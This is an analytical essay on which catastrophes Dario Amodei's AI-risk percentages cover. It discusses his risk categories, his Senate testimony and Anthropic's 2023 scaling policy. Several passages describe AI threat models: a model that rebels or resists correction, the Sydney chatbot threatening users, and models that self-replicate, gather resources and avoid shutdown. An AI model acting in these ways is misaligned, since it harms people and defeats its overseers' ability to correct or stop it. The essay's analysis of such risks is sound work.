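# Which catastrophes Dario Amodei counts in his 10–25 percent estimate of AI risk

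## The figure and the terms needed to read it

Dario Amodei is an American artificial intelligence researcher and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In October 2023 he put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent. In September 2025 he gave 25 percent. Journalists have printed these numbers beside other people's estimates of human extinction, though he may not mean extinction. He has also warned of engineered pandemics, AI-backed dictatorship and mass unemployment, and it is not immediately clear which of these his estimates include.

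Amodei studied physics at Stanford and took a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton. He worked at Baidu and Google Brain before joining OpenAI in 2016, where he led a safety team, became vice president of research and worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the models behind ChatGPT. He left in 2020 after a dispute with the company's leadership, and the next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI staff. His estimate of AI risk therefore concerns a technology he builds and sells. In *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*, written for Fortune, Oreskovic (2023) reported that Anthropic was founded on the idea that language models can grow far more capable as developers add computing power, so developers have to design them for safety from the start.

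### What p(doom) measures

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability that AI leads to disaster. In probability theory, P(X) means the probability of an event X. The term began among the rationalists, an online community strongly interested in probability and AI. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. Published estimates range from under 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to above 99 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

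Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, and some comes from the word "doom", which has no agreed meaning. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives three senses in use: literal human extinction, the collapse of civilization, and humanity's loss of control over society. A collapse would leave survivors, who might rebuild. A lasting loss of control could leave billions of people alive, perhaps even comfortable, but unable to take back the decisions that govern their lives.

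One person can assign quite different probabilities to these events without contradiction. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom). He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, and the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 percent.

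The estimates also cover different periods. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4 percent and the median 5 percent. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Hubinger's number, Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for extinction and Amodei's 25 percent within a few lines of one another, so a reader could easily mistake them for estimates of the same thing.

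A civilization-scale catastrophe, the broadest event considered here, is harm grave enough to damage human civilization as a whole. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses a near equivalent, "civilization-level damage", for the danger that Amodei described in an essay that January. The term covers extinction, but it would also cover an engineered pandemic that killed a third of the world's people. Because every extinction is a civilization-scale catastrophe, a consistent person's P(extinction) can never exceed their P(civilization-scale catastrophe), but it can be far smaller. Someone who gives 25 percent for a civilization-scale catastrophe might give 20 percent for extinction, or 2 percent.

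A percentage alone also doesn't show whether the probability is unconditional or conditional. An unconditional probability averages over everything that companies and governments might do, while a conditional one assumes a particular course of action. Amodei drew this distinction in September 2026, when Anderson Cooper of CNN asked him about the risk of extinction. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he objected that a fixed percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when the risk is very low if the industry takes the right paths and much higher if it takes the wrong one. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026) reports that he said of unconditional probabilities in the same interview, "I used to talk in that way".

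In symbols, with C for catastrophe and only two paths to choose from:

P(C) = P(right path) × P(C | right path) + P(wrong path) × P(C | wrong path)

As a made-up example, suppose the world has an 80 percent chance of taking the right path, where the risk is 5 percent, and a 20 percent chance of taking the wrong one, where the risk is 80 percent. The total risk is 4 + 16 = 20 percent. An even chance of either path, with a risk of 10 percent on the right one and 30 percent on the wrong one, also gives 5 + 15 = 20 percent. The choice of path matters much more in the first case than in the second, but the total alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

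### The four components

Amodei sorts the dangers most fully in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appears around 2027, with about 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, and together able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about. Four of his answers recur, under various names, in his interviews and testimony. Each is a component, meaning one of the separate kinds of catastrophe that could together make up a total estimate.

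Autonomy risk, which other writers call misalignment or loss of control, is the danger that an AI system itself acts against human intentions. For example, the many science-fiction stories about AI revolt in a model's training data could lead it to rebel.

Misuse for destruction means people using AI to cause mass harm, especially with biological weapons. For example, a terrorist group with no trained biologist might make and release a deadly virus by following a model's step-by-step instructions.

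Misuse for seizing power means that a state, company or other group uses AI to gain or keep illegitimate control over others. A government might use its lead in AI to subdue other countries, and the result could be what Amodei calls a "global totalitarian dictatorship" in a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*.

Economic disruption covers job loss and concentration of wealth severe enough to destabilize society. Amodei has said publicly that AI might eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and this could happen before the people who held them find other work.

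The essay's fifth heading, indirect effects, is a catch-all for whatever else very fast change might disrupt, so it is harder to treat as a separate kind of catastrophe.

Amodei reaches these categories roughly by elimination. He first asks what the imaginary country itself intends, which gives autonomy risk. He then assumes that the country follows instructions and asks whether they might come from a terrorist who wants destruction, or from a dictator or rogue company that wants control. Finally, he supposes that the country threatens nobody's security and trades peacefully, and asks whether its productivity alone could do severe harm.

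The categories are based on cause, so the same kind of damage can fall under more than one of them. A pandemic counts as misuse for destruction if a model made the virus on a terrorist's instructions, and as autonomy risk if the model made it against everyone's wishes. The Axios explainer that lists the senses of "doom" divides the risks differently. It has only two broad paths to catastrophe, humans weaponizing AI and humans losing control of it, and its examples of what a rogue AI might do include developing weapons for malicious people. A catastrophe can also have mixed causes. If a state trains an AI system for conquest and then loses control of it, the result is partly misuse for seizing power and partly autonomy risk.

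### Inclusion, severity and weight

To understand a total like 25 percent, readers need to know which kinds of outcome it includes, how bad an outcome must be to count, and how much of the total each kind contributes. Discussions of p(doom) tend to conflate these three questions.

In a 2026 essay, Amodei lists AI dangers that worry him, but the list doesn't settle inclusion, meaning which dangers his estimate counts. A person can worry about mass unemployment and still leave it out when an interviewer asks for the odds of catastrophe. Amodei also warns in the essay that nothing there is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". The essay is good evidence of which dangers he took seriously when he wrote it, but much weaker evidence of what he was counting when he answered a question on a podcast in 2023. What he said in and around that answer is stronger evidence.

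Severity matters because every component includes both small and enormous events. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen could kill a hundred people or a billion. Mass unemployment could mean a miserable decade or bring down governments across the world. An event counts as a catastrophe above some threshold between these extremes, but the speaker rarely says where that threshold is.

Changing the threshold affects some components more than others. If only extinction counts, economic disruption adds almost nothing to the total, because even universal job loss would not by itself end the species. Misuse for seizing power also shrinks, since a dictator normally wants people to rule. Autonomy risk probably shrinks less, because some of the feared outcomes involve the death of everyone. If the threshold is lasting damage to civilization, dictatorship and economic collapse can count again. Someone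 may therefore include a component in their list of risks even though it adds almost nothing to their estimate.

This confusion already appears in the coverage. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which reported his 25 percent estimate, explains p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". That definition is Axios's own, and it sets the threshold at or near extinction. A later Axios explainer allows the wider senses and describes Amodei's earlier range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Neither description can replace Amodei's own account of what he meant.

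A component's weight is its share of the total. Two people could both estimate the risk at 20 percent, with one assigning 18 points to autonomy risk and 2 to misuse for destruction, and the other doing the reverse. (This assumes for simplicity that the two kinds never occur together.) If both kinds of risk were equally easy to reduce, the first person would want most of the money to go to alignment research, and the second would want most of it spent on keeping dangerous biological knowledge and materials out of the wrong hands.

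Speakers seldom give such a breakdown. More often they say that one danger worries them more than another, and "weight" can also be used loosely for this degree of concern. But concern is poor evidence of probability. A danger may worry someone because it is likely, but also because it is close or hardly anyone is working on it. Someone who says "I worry more about bioweapons" may still think bioweapons are the less probable catastrophe.

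### Amodei's public numbers

The record consists mainly of three public numbers. The earliest comes from Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in Deer Valley, Utah, where the journalist Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei whether he was ultimately an optimist or a pessimist about AI.

The 10–25 percent figure dates from October 2023, when Amodei gave a long interview to Logan Bartlett, a software investor who hosts a podcast. The episode page for The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023) lists a chapter near the end called "Probability of AI Catastrophe". A sister podcast republished the conversation as Unsupervised Learning's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on the Future of AGI*, whose longer title includes "AI Doom Chances". The producers thus used both "catastrophe" and "doom" for the same exchange. The wording of the estimate appears in Newcomer's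 *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)*, a podcast episode from the same month that quotes Amodei without naming the interview.

The 2025 number was his reply to Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, who had asked him on stage for his p(doom).

| Date | Occasion | Number | The event, in Amodei's words | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2023 | Fortune Brainstorm Tech conference, Utah | "maybe 10% or 20%" | "this will go wrong" | Oreskovic |
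| October 6, 2023 (release date) | Interview on The Logan Bartlett Show | 10–25 percent | "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | Newcomer for the wording, The Logan Bartlett Show for the occasion |
| September 17, 2025 | Axios AI+ DC Summit, Washington | 25 percent | "things go really, really badly" | Axios |

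## Summer 2023: risks sorted by how soon they arrive

Amodei classified AI risks in print years before interviewers asked him for a percentage. In June 2016, while he worked at Google Brain, he and five other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper defines accidents as harmful behavior that nobody intended and that results from a badly designed AI system. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its own vision. If they reward it only for speed, it might knock over a vase in its way. The fault in such accidents lies in the objective or the training.

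The paper leaves other harms to other researchers, including privacy, fairness, security and "abuse", meaning the use of machine learning to attack or harm people. According to a footnote, a criminal who fools a face recognition system creates a security problem, while one who trains a "smart hacker" program to break into websites commits abuse. The paper puts the economic and social consequences of machine learning under another heading, policy.

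Three of the four components are already recognizable here. Accidents resemble autonomy risk, abuse resembles misuse for destruction, and policy includes economic disruption. The fourth, seizure of power, has no separate heading.

However, an accident in this sense can be as small as a broken vase. Amodei and his colleagues avoided extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective, because they thought these could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" and gave no probability for it. Later researchers have mostly used the paper as a list of technical problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), for instance, matches three of the five problems with real-world cases to see what the categories miss. The original paper shows that Amodei separated accidents from misuse early on,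 but not how likely he thought either was.

### "Maybe 10% or 20%"

At Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference on July 10, 2023, Jeremy Kahn asked Amodei about existential risks from AI, and Amodei answered by dividing AI risks into short-term, medium-term and long-term. According to Oreskovic, the short-term risks were problems that already existed, such as bias and misinformation. The medium-term risks would come in "a couple years", when models good at science, engineering and biology would let people do very bad things they otherwise couldn't. The long-term risks would come from models that act in the world, through a robot or over the internet, and might become too autonomous for people to stop. He put existential risk at the extreme end of the long-term risks and told the audience not to "freak out about" it yet.

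Kahn also asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, but put the risk that "this will go wrong" at 10 or 20 percent. He didn't say what "this" referred to.

The estimate can hardly refer to the short-term risks, because bias and misinformation were already happening and nobody would have put their probability at 10 or 20 percent. That leaves the medium-term and long-term risks together, or the long-term risks alone. It probably includes both, since Kahn asked about AI as a whole and Amodei contrasted the bad outcome with one in which "things will go really well", which would be an odd description of a world that had just suffered an AI-assisted pandemic. But the conversation had begun with existential risk, and he may still have had it in mind.

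The long-term risks alone can't exceed 10 or 20 percent if that figure covers every kind of catastrophe. If it covers only the long-term risks, Amodei's total for all catastrophes must be at least that high, since medium-term misuse could only add to it. "Go wrong" also leaves open how severe the outcome must be, unlike the phrase about civilization that he attached to his 10–25 percent range in October.

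### The Senate testimony

On July 25, Amodei appeared before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. His prepared text, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), has the same three classes and fills them in. They match the four components only loosely:

| Class | Expected arrival | What he put in it | Nearest components |
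|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | Already present, or imminent | Privacy, copyright, bias, factual errors, misinformation and propaganda | None at catastrophic scale |
| Medium-term | Two to three years | Large-scale destruction, particularly through biology; a changed balance of power between nations | Misuse for destruction, and perhaps misuse for seizing power |
| Long-term | No date given | Loss of control over autonomous systems, up to a threat to humanity as a whole; misuse of such systems; catastrophic mistakes | Autonomy risk, and misuse again |
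| Outside the classes | A different form in each period | Effects on employment | Economic disruption |

Misuse appears in two periods because a highly autonomous system could also serve a malicious owner. Amodei did not assign job loss to a single period, writing that AI's effects on employment "don't fit neatly in one bucket", and he did not explain in his testimony how it might become a catastrophe.

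Amodei sorted the risks by how soon they would arrive because he thought AI was moving so fast that Congress should make policy for the technology of two or three years later. At the same hearing, Bengio sorted risks by cause. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, shows him dividing severe risks into those that malicious people cause intentionally and those that arise when an AI system develops strategies at odds with human values.

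### What Anthropic found about biological weapons

Most of Amodei's testimony on particular dangers concerned biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the need for that expertise helps keep the public safe. In the six months before he testified, Anthropic had studied whether language models could supply the missing knowledge, working with outside specialists whom Amodei called "world-class biosecurity experts" but did not name.

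It found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei warned of a "substantial risk" that in two to three years AI would supply all the missing pieces, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place. Many more people could then carry out a large-scale attack. Pressed for recommendations at the end of the hearing, he told the senators to think of 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

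Amodei described the results only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. The secrecy is understandable, since a full account might help an attacker, but it meant the public had to take the extrapolation largely on trust.

Amodei explained the work further about a week later in Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a podcast interview released in August. The experts had gone through the whole multi-step process of an attack, rather than simply asking a model for dangerous facts. Much of the missing knowledge was practical, such as how to tell from a failed experiment that the temperature had been too high or too low. The models usually couldn't provide it, though sometimes they could. Sometimes they made things up, and Amodei said this was what kept people safe. He based the forecast on the improvement from earlier models to the best ones of 2023.

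In the same interview, Patel reminded Amodei that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and said that the fear now looked laughable. Amodei replied that he wouldn't call danger within two or three years certain: "It could be 50-50." That is his estimate of the chance that models acquire a dangerous ability. The chance that somebody uses that ability to cause a catastrophe should be lower, because an attacker would also need the will, the materials and some luck, and would have to get past any safeguards.

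Later evidence on the forecast is limited. When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said that the underlying technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, but this was his own assessment of the general pace of AI and didn't test the biological claim. The absence of an attack would not refute that claim, because he had predicted what models could do without safeguards. The relevant test is whether such a model can guide someone through the missing steps. He returns to the subject in his January 2026 essay.

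### Why the order of arrival is not a weighting

In his opening statement to the subcommittee, Amodei said he would concentrate on the medium-term risks because they presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity". He did not say that an engineered pandemic was more likely than a loss of control over AI, and he gave no percentage for any catastrophe in his written testimony or opening statement.

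Another reason Amodei emphasized nearer-term risks was that he thought long-term ones were too abstract and distant for legislators to tackle directly. He wrote that long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" but were "at least potentially real", and noted that he and the heads of other AI companies had signed a public statement that humanity should not neglect them. But he suggested that it might be best to begin with more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". This was advice about what Congress could usefully do in 2023, and he could have given it even if he thought autonomy risk was the larger part of the total.

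A made-up example shows how far the two orderings can come apart. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI can guide a biological attack by 2026, and a 4 percent chance that a civilization-scale pandemic follows if it can. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance of highly autonomous AI by 2035, and a 15 percent chance that people catastrophically lose control of it if it arrives:

Biological misuse: 0.50 × 0.04 = 0.02, or 2 percent

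Autonomy: 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135, or 13.5 percent

Biological misuse arrives nine years earlier than autonomy but contributes far less. If the chance of a pandemic, given the capability, were 30 percent instead of 4, biological misuse would contribute 15 percent and autonomy would come second, even with the same arrival dates. A danger that arrives early has more years in which to do harm, but that matters little if the risk in each year is tiny.

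Amodei also thought the gap between the periods might be short. He told the senators that the risks from truly autonomous models were more than two or three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that". When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about AutoGPT, a program that uses a chatbot to take actions on the internet, Amodei answered that such systems were not yet very effective but might be "a taste of the future", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. He told Patel that serious danger would come first from misuse, but that trouble with alignment "might not be very far behind that at all".

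### Misuse and misalignment

Patel asked Amodei whether misuse or misalignment would look like the bigger problem in 30 years. Amodei said he was worried about both, and thought it would take much less than 30 years to find out. He argued that anyone who takes misalignment seriously has to take misuse seriously too.

Amodei's argument starts from the pessimists' premise that a future model could take over the world by itself. If its developers learn to control it, the model will reliably do what some people want. If those people are a small group with no regard for everyone else, they can have it take over the world for them. He concluded that misuse could have "similar levels of consequences" to misalignment.

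So solving alignment would not prevent misuse, and might even make it easier, because a would-be dictator would want a model that follows orders. A well-governed company or state could also still build a model that it failed to control. The misuse in this argument is seizure of power, whereas the Senate testimony focused mainly on bioterrorism. Seizing power would take AI about as capable as an AI takeover would, so the two risks would probably arrive around the same time.

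Patel raised an objection from people more pessimistic than Amodei, that worrying about a model obeying the wrong people assumes somebody has made it obey, which may never happen. Amodei agreed that misuse would hardly matter if alignment were completely unsolvable, because "we're dead anyway", but he did not believe it was unsolvable. He said that any plan that ends well must deal with misalignment, the balance of power between countries, and individuals who can do harm that others can't easily stop.

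This is a good argument about what to plan for, but it doesn't settle how the probability divides. Call the chance of a catastrophic loss of control *a*, and the chance that some group seizes power if AI stays controllable *s*. If only controllable AI can serve a seizure of power, then:

P(seizure of power) = (1 − *a*) × *s*

Someone who puts *a* at 90 percent can give seizure of power at most 10 percent, whatever value they give *s*. Someone who puts both *a* and *s* at 10 percent gets nearly equal chances of loss of control (10 percent) and seizure of power (9 percent). Amodei's disagreement with the pessimists is therefore partly about *a*, and he would not give a figure for it. When Patel asked how he divided his probability between alignment being trivial, difficult but solvable, and practically impossible, he answered that he was "not super into questions like what's your probability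 distribution of X". He thought all three were likely enough to take seriously.

Amodei expected powerful models that can act on their own, and said that if one wanted to destroy humanity, people would have "basically no ability to stop it". He also thought developers were bad at controlling the models they already had, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had threatened its users. These two points were enough to worry him, even without a detailed theory of why an AI would turn hostile. He put "substantial probability mass" on a complete disaster happening in a way nobody had anticipated. If his later estimates reflect this view, they include failures he could not describe in advance.

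### Who should control powerful AI

If an obedient model can give whoever commands it control of the world, somebody has to decide who commands it. At the Senate hearing, Josh Hawley had imagined one, two or three corporations controlling AI and becoming "basically governments unto themselves". In his written testimony, Amodei warned only of a shift in power between nations. With Patel he went further and said that control of such powerful systems would need substantial involvement from a government or a group of governments. He wanted a politically legitimate process that included the developers, elected authorities and the people AI would affect, and he didn't want to hand the systems to the United Nations or to "whoever happens to be in office at a given time". He admitted he didn't know what that process would look like.

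Patel asked whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would control human-level AI if the company built it. The trust, which Anthropic was then setting up, was a panel of experts that would gradually gain the power to appoint most of the company's board. Amodei said that the trust made decisions for Anthropic, and that this did not entitle the company to make decisions about such AI for humanity. He said a body with that role would need many more people from around the world. He also disliked the idea of any single AI constitution running the world, and thought a good future had to end in something more decentralized.

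Even a legitimate process could fail if someone stole the model. When asked whether Anthropic could protect Claude 2 from a state whose top priority was stealing it, Amodei said the state "would succeed."

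## October 2023: what the 10–25 percent answer puts together

In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that he didn't much like questions about probability distributions, but about two months later he gave Logan Bartlett a 10 to 25 percent probability of a civilization-scale catastrophe. Fortune (2023) had quoted a similar figure from him in July, "maybe 10% or 20%", but he hadn't explained what would have to go wrong. In the Bartlett interview he appears to have listed the dangers he was adding together.

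### Where the wording comes from

On October 17, 11 days after the interview came out, Newcomer quoted the opening of Amodei's answer, where he estimated the "chance that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Later that month IBTimes UK, the British edition of International Business Times, quoted a list of causes from the same interview: "the risk of something going wrong with the model itself", the risk of "people or organisations or nation states misusing the model", and the risk of the model "inducing conflict among them".

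Both outlets include the phrase about the scale of human civilization, so that part is fairly secure. Only IBTimes UK has the list, and its article is a little careless about dates. It dates the interview to "last week" and puts the AI summit at Bletchley Park, which opened on November 1, in the following week. The article must therefore have appeared in late October, more than two weeks after the episode. This is no reason to reject a direct quotation, but a second source would be better because so much depends on this sentence.

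The list probably describes what the range covers, but this is an inference, because neither outlet prints Bartlett's question or puts the range and the list in one sentence. The list opens with the risk of "something going wrong", which closely resembles the wording of the estimate, and Amodei joins the causes together as a person does when explaining a total. He might instead have named these dangers elsewhere in the interview, for instance in the seven minutes that The Logan Bartlett Show labels "Dario's Biggest AI Safety Concerns", in which case they would simply be things that worried him.

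The quotation in IBTimes UK ends after the words about conflict, and Amodei may have said more. If he added, for example, that society might fail to cope with the change, his estimate would cover more than the three printed causes, and there would be a much stronger case that it includes economic disruption.

### Catastrophe or "everything goes fine"

IBTimes UK also quotes Amodei's odds for the good outcome. He gave a 75 to 90 percent chance that "this technology is developed and everything goes fine". These numbers are exactly what remains when one subtracts the two ends of his range from 100:

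100 − 25 = 75

100 − 10 = 90

Amodei was dividing the future into two possibilities, a catastrophe for civilization and everything going fine. Many futures fit neither description. Terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen that kills 20,000 people, or job losses might cause ten years of poverty and unrest in rich countries before governments found a remedy. Few people would call either future fine, but neither would damage civilization as a whole. Since the two probabilities add up to 100 percent, such futures have to be counted under one or the other.

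If Amodei counted them as catastrophes, his threshold was much lower than "the scale of human civilization" suggests. If he counted them as fine, he used "fine" to mean only that civilization survives. The second reading is more plausible, because he described the catastrophe in very strong words and because people often say everything will be fine without meaning that nothing bad will happen.

The chance that AI does serious harm could therefore be a good deal higher than Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, since tens of thousands of people might die in a future that he counted as fine. The good side also includes far better futures. Amodei said that if people could avoid the downsides, curing cancer and extending human lifespan were not "outside the scope of what this can do".

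This division has no obvious place for a world in which nobody ever builds powerful AI, so Amodei apparently assumed somebody would. He also gave no deadline in the words the two outlets quote, so readers can't convert the estimate into a risk per year.

### The causes one by one

Amodei named a danger if his words describe it directly. He implied it if his words describe something wider and he had recently treated the danger as an example of it. His words are merely compatible with the danger if they neither suggest it nor rule it out.

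The first item in Amodei's list, "something going wrong with the model itself," describes misaligned autonomous AI, though he didn't use that term. The phrase also covers simple errors by a model with no aims of its own, such as one that runs a country's power stations and mistakenly shuts them all down. Amodei had put catastrophic mistakes of this kind next to loss of control in his Senate testimony. But to damage a whole civilization, an error would have to spread very far before anyone corrected it, so a model that resists correction is the more likely cause.

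Amodei implied bioweapons, though biology doesn't come up in the quoted words and "misusing the model" could refer to anything from fraud to war. In July, he had told the Senate that future systems might be "misused to cause large-scale destruction", above all in biology. In September, Anthropic (2023) announced a new safety policy and gave terrorists or state actors creating bioweapons as its example of deliberate misuse. It would be very odd if the company's chief executive had left bioweapons out when he talked about catastrophic misuse in October.

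He probably also implied authoritarian seizure of power, though the evidence for this is weaker. He mentioned organizations and nation states, the actors most able to seize power, but didn't say what they might do. A state could misuse a model to make a pathogen or wreck a rival's banks without gaining control over anybody. In his July testimony, he had also used the word "misused" in connection with destruction, and had brought up the balance of power between nations in a separate sentence.

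The better evidence is his August conversation with Patel, in which he counted a small group's takeover of the world as misuse. His October estimate would exclude such a takeover only if he was using "misuse" more narrowly than he had two months earlier. This is possible, since people don't keep strictly to definitions on podcasts, but there is no sign of it in the quoted words. He also doesn't say there which kind of group he feared most. It could be an autocratic government, an elected government that stops holding elections, or an AI company.

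The clause about conflict describes something different from misuse. Suppose one government sees that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI and bombs its data centers, and a nuclear war follows. The existence of AI would have led to that war without any model malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. Amodei's remark to the Senate about the balance of power fits this kind of conflict at least as well as it fits seizure of power.

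None of the four components is specifically about this kind of war. The closest is misuse for seizing power, because the attacker fears the other side's dominance, but the war could destroy both states before either dominated anyone. The clause could also describe a model that takes a more active part, for example by sending false reports of an attack to the commanders of two armies. That would be misuse if someone had told the model to do it, and autonomy risk otherwise.

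Amodei's answer could cover economic disruption, since he spoke of conflict among people as well as among states, and mass unemployment might cause such conflict. But he didn't mention jobs or wealth in the quoted words, so anyone who includes unemployment in the 2023 estimate is relying on what he said later.

The list doesn't show how he divided the probability among the three causes. He may not have thought people were the larger part of the problem, even though two of the causes involve human wrongdoing or conflict.

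The next segment of the interview, which the episode page calls "Misuse of AI", lasts almost four minutes, about a minute longer than the segment on probability. Neither Newcomer nor IBTimes UK attributes a quotation specifically to it. Its title supports the view that misuse was a serious part of what Amodei had in mind, since the conversation went straight from the estimate to that subject. But the segment is not evidence that misuse was the largest part, since an interviewer may stay on a subject because it is interesting or easier for listeners to picture.

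### What "the scale of human civilization" leaves out

Human extinction would certainly meet Amodei's threshold. The show's producers gave extinction, or something near it, a separate 35-second chapter titled "Will AI destroy humanity?", almost 40 minutes before the estimate. When Amodei gave the estimate, he used a phrase that covers much more than extinction and did not define it.

"Scale" could refer to how much of the world an event affects or to how badly it damages what it affects. Covid-19 reached nearly every country and killed millions of people, but it was not catastrophic for civilization, because by October 2023 governments, schools and markets were working much as they had before. An engineered pandemic that killed five million people, about 0.06 percent of the world's population, would probably not be catastrophic for civilization either, for the same reason.

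A pandemic must count at some higher death toll. The Black Death may have killed a third of the people in Europe and a tenth of those in the world. A tenth of today's world population is about 800 million people, and it is hard to believe that Amodei would have described a future with that many deaths as one in which everything goes fine. His threshold for a pandemic therefore probably lies between five million and 800 million deaths, a range so wide that two people could accept his phrase and disagree about most of the pandemics within it. The number of deaths might not be the best measure. A disease that killed 50 million people, but kept so many others at home that food and electricity supplies failed, could do more lasting damage than one that killed twice as many.

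Most biological attacks would fall well short of any threshold in that range, so bioweapons' share of the 10–25 percent depends on the chance of the very worst attacks. That chance may be a small fraction of the chance of any biological attack.

A stable dictatorship might kill relatively few people and still be a disaster for civilization. Researchers who study existential risk include both extinction and any other event that would permanently and drastically limit humanity's potential. A permanent world dictatorship would meet that definition even if nobody died. Amodei didn't mention existential risk in the quoted words, but "civilization" refers to institutions and freedoms at least as naturally as to the number of people alive.

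Whether a dictatorship counts depends on how much of the world it rules and for how long. Several countries already have stable dictatorships, and people don't usually say that human civilization has gone catastrophically wrong because of them. One more, with AI to watch its citizens, would be terrible for them but would hardly meet the threshold by itself. A regime that used AI to rule the whole world, with no prospect of anyone removing it, almost certainly would meet it. Cases in between are doubtful, such as a bloc that controls half the world for 50 years and then collapses.

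Other causes also count only if the harm is severe enough. A nuclear war between great powers would be large enough, unlike a border war over a chip factory. An AI system that escaped from its developers and stole money for a month before someone shut it down would be a case of autonomy risk, but the harm would be too small to include in Amodei's estimate.

### How Anthropic defined a catastrophe

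Anthropic was using the word "catastrophe" for much smaller events at the time. On September 19, 17 days before the interview came out, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about how it would test, secure and release more powerful models. Bartlett and Amodei discussed the policy for about seven minutes. The company has since rewritten it, and the version in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, but the 2023 text is the one to compare with Amodei's estimate.

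Anthropic defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage", that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, were about that large. Five thousand deaths would be roughly one in every 1.6 million people worldwide, and a thousandth of the five million deaths in the imagined pandemic.

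Anthropic added in a footnote that some catastrophes could be much worse than its examples. The footnote also excludes from the definition "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which the company called important but outside the document's scope.

Each definition covers some events that the other does not. If a model gave a terrorist the missing steps for an attack that killed 5,000 people, Anthropic would have called it a catastrophe, but Amodei's phrase would not cover it. Amodei's phrase would cover a war between two nuclear powers that started because one was about to win the race for AI. Anthropic's definition probably would not, because the damage would come from missiles and the decisions of governments. An AI system that killed most of humanity would meet both definitions.

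The two probabilities can be compared only for harm that AI causes directly:

P(direct civilization-scale catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe as Anthropic defined it)

The same rule ties extinction to civilization-scale catastrophe. It doesn't hold for Amodei's whole 10–25 percent if that includes wars and other indirect damage.

Anthropic identified "at least two general sources" of catastrophic risk. One was misuse, such as helping individuals create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threats. The other, "autonomy and replication", covered models that might spread and act against the intentions of their designers or users even if nobody meant to misuse them. These correspond closely to the first two causes in Amodei's list. Conflict between states is missing, as expected given the exclusion of indirect processes.

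The description of misuse doesn't mention seizure of power either. A government might use AI to end elections without causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So a bloodless dictatorship could be among the worst outcomes in Amodei's estimate without meeting the definition of catastrophe that his company had just adopted.

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which Anthropic modeled loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Both routes to catastrophe run through them:

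| Level | Misuse | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2, where Anthropic placed Claude 2 | Some dangerous information, but no more useful than a search engine or too unreliable to raise the risk much | No significant risk from a model copying itself |
| ASL-3 | Access to the model substantially raises the risk of a deliberate catastrophe | Early signs of self-replication in the laboratory, measured by a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks |
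| ASL-4, an early guess | AI is the main source of national security risk in a major area, or release without safeguards could cause millions of deaths | The model can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, though a focused human effort could still stop it |

Anthropic judged that Claude 2 did not yet seem to pose a significant risk of catastrophe by either route, but saw "a real risk" that the next generation would reach ASL-3. If a 2023 model posed no significant risk of even a few thousand deaths, almost all of the 10–25 percent risk must come from models that did not yet exist.

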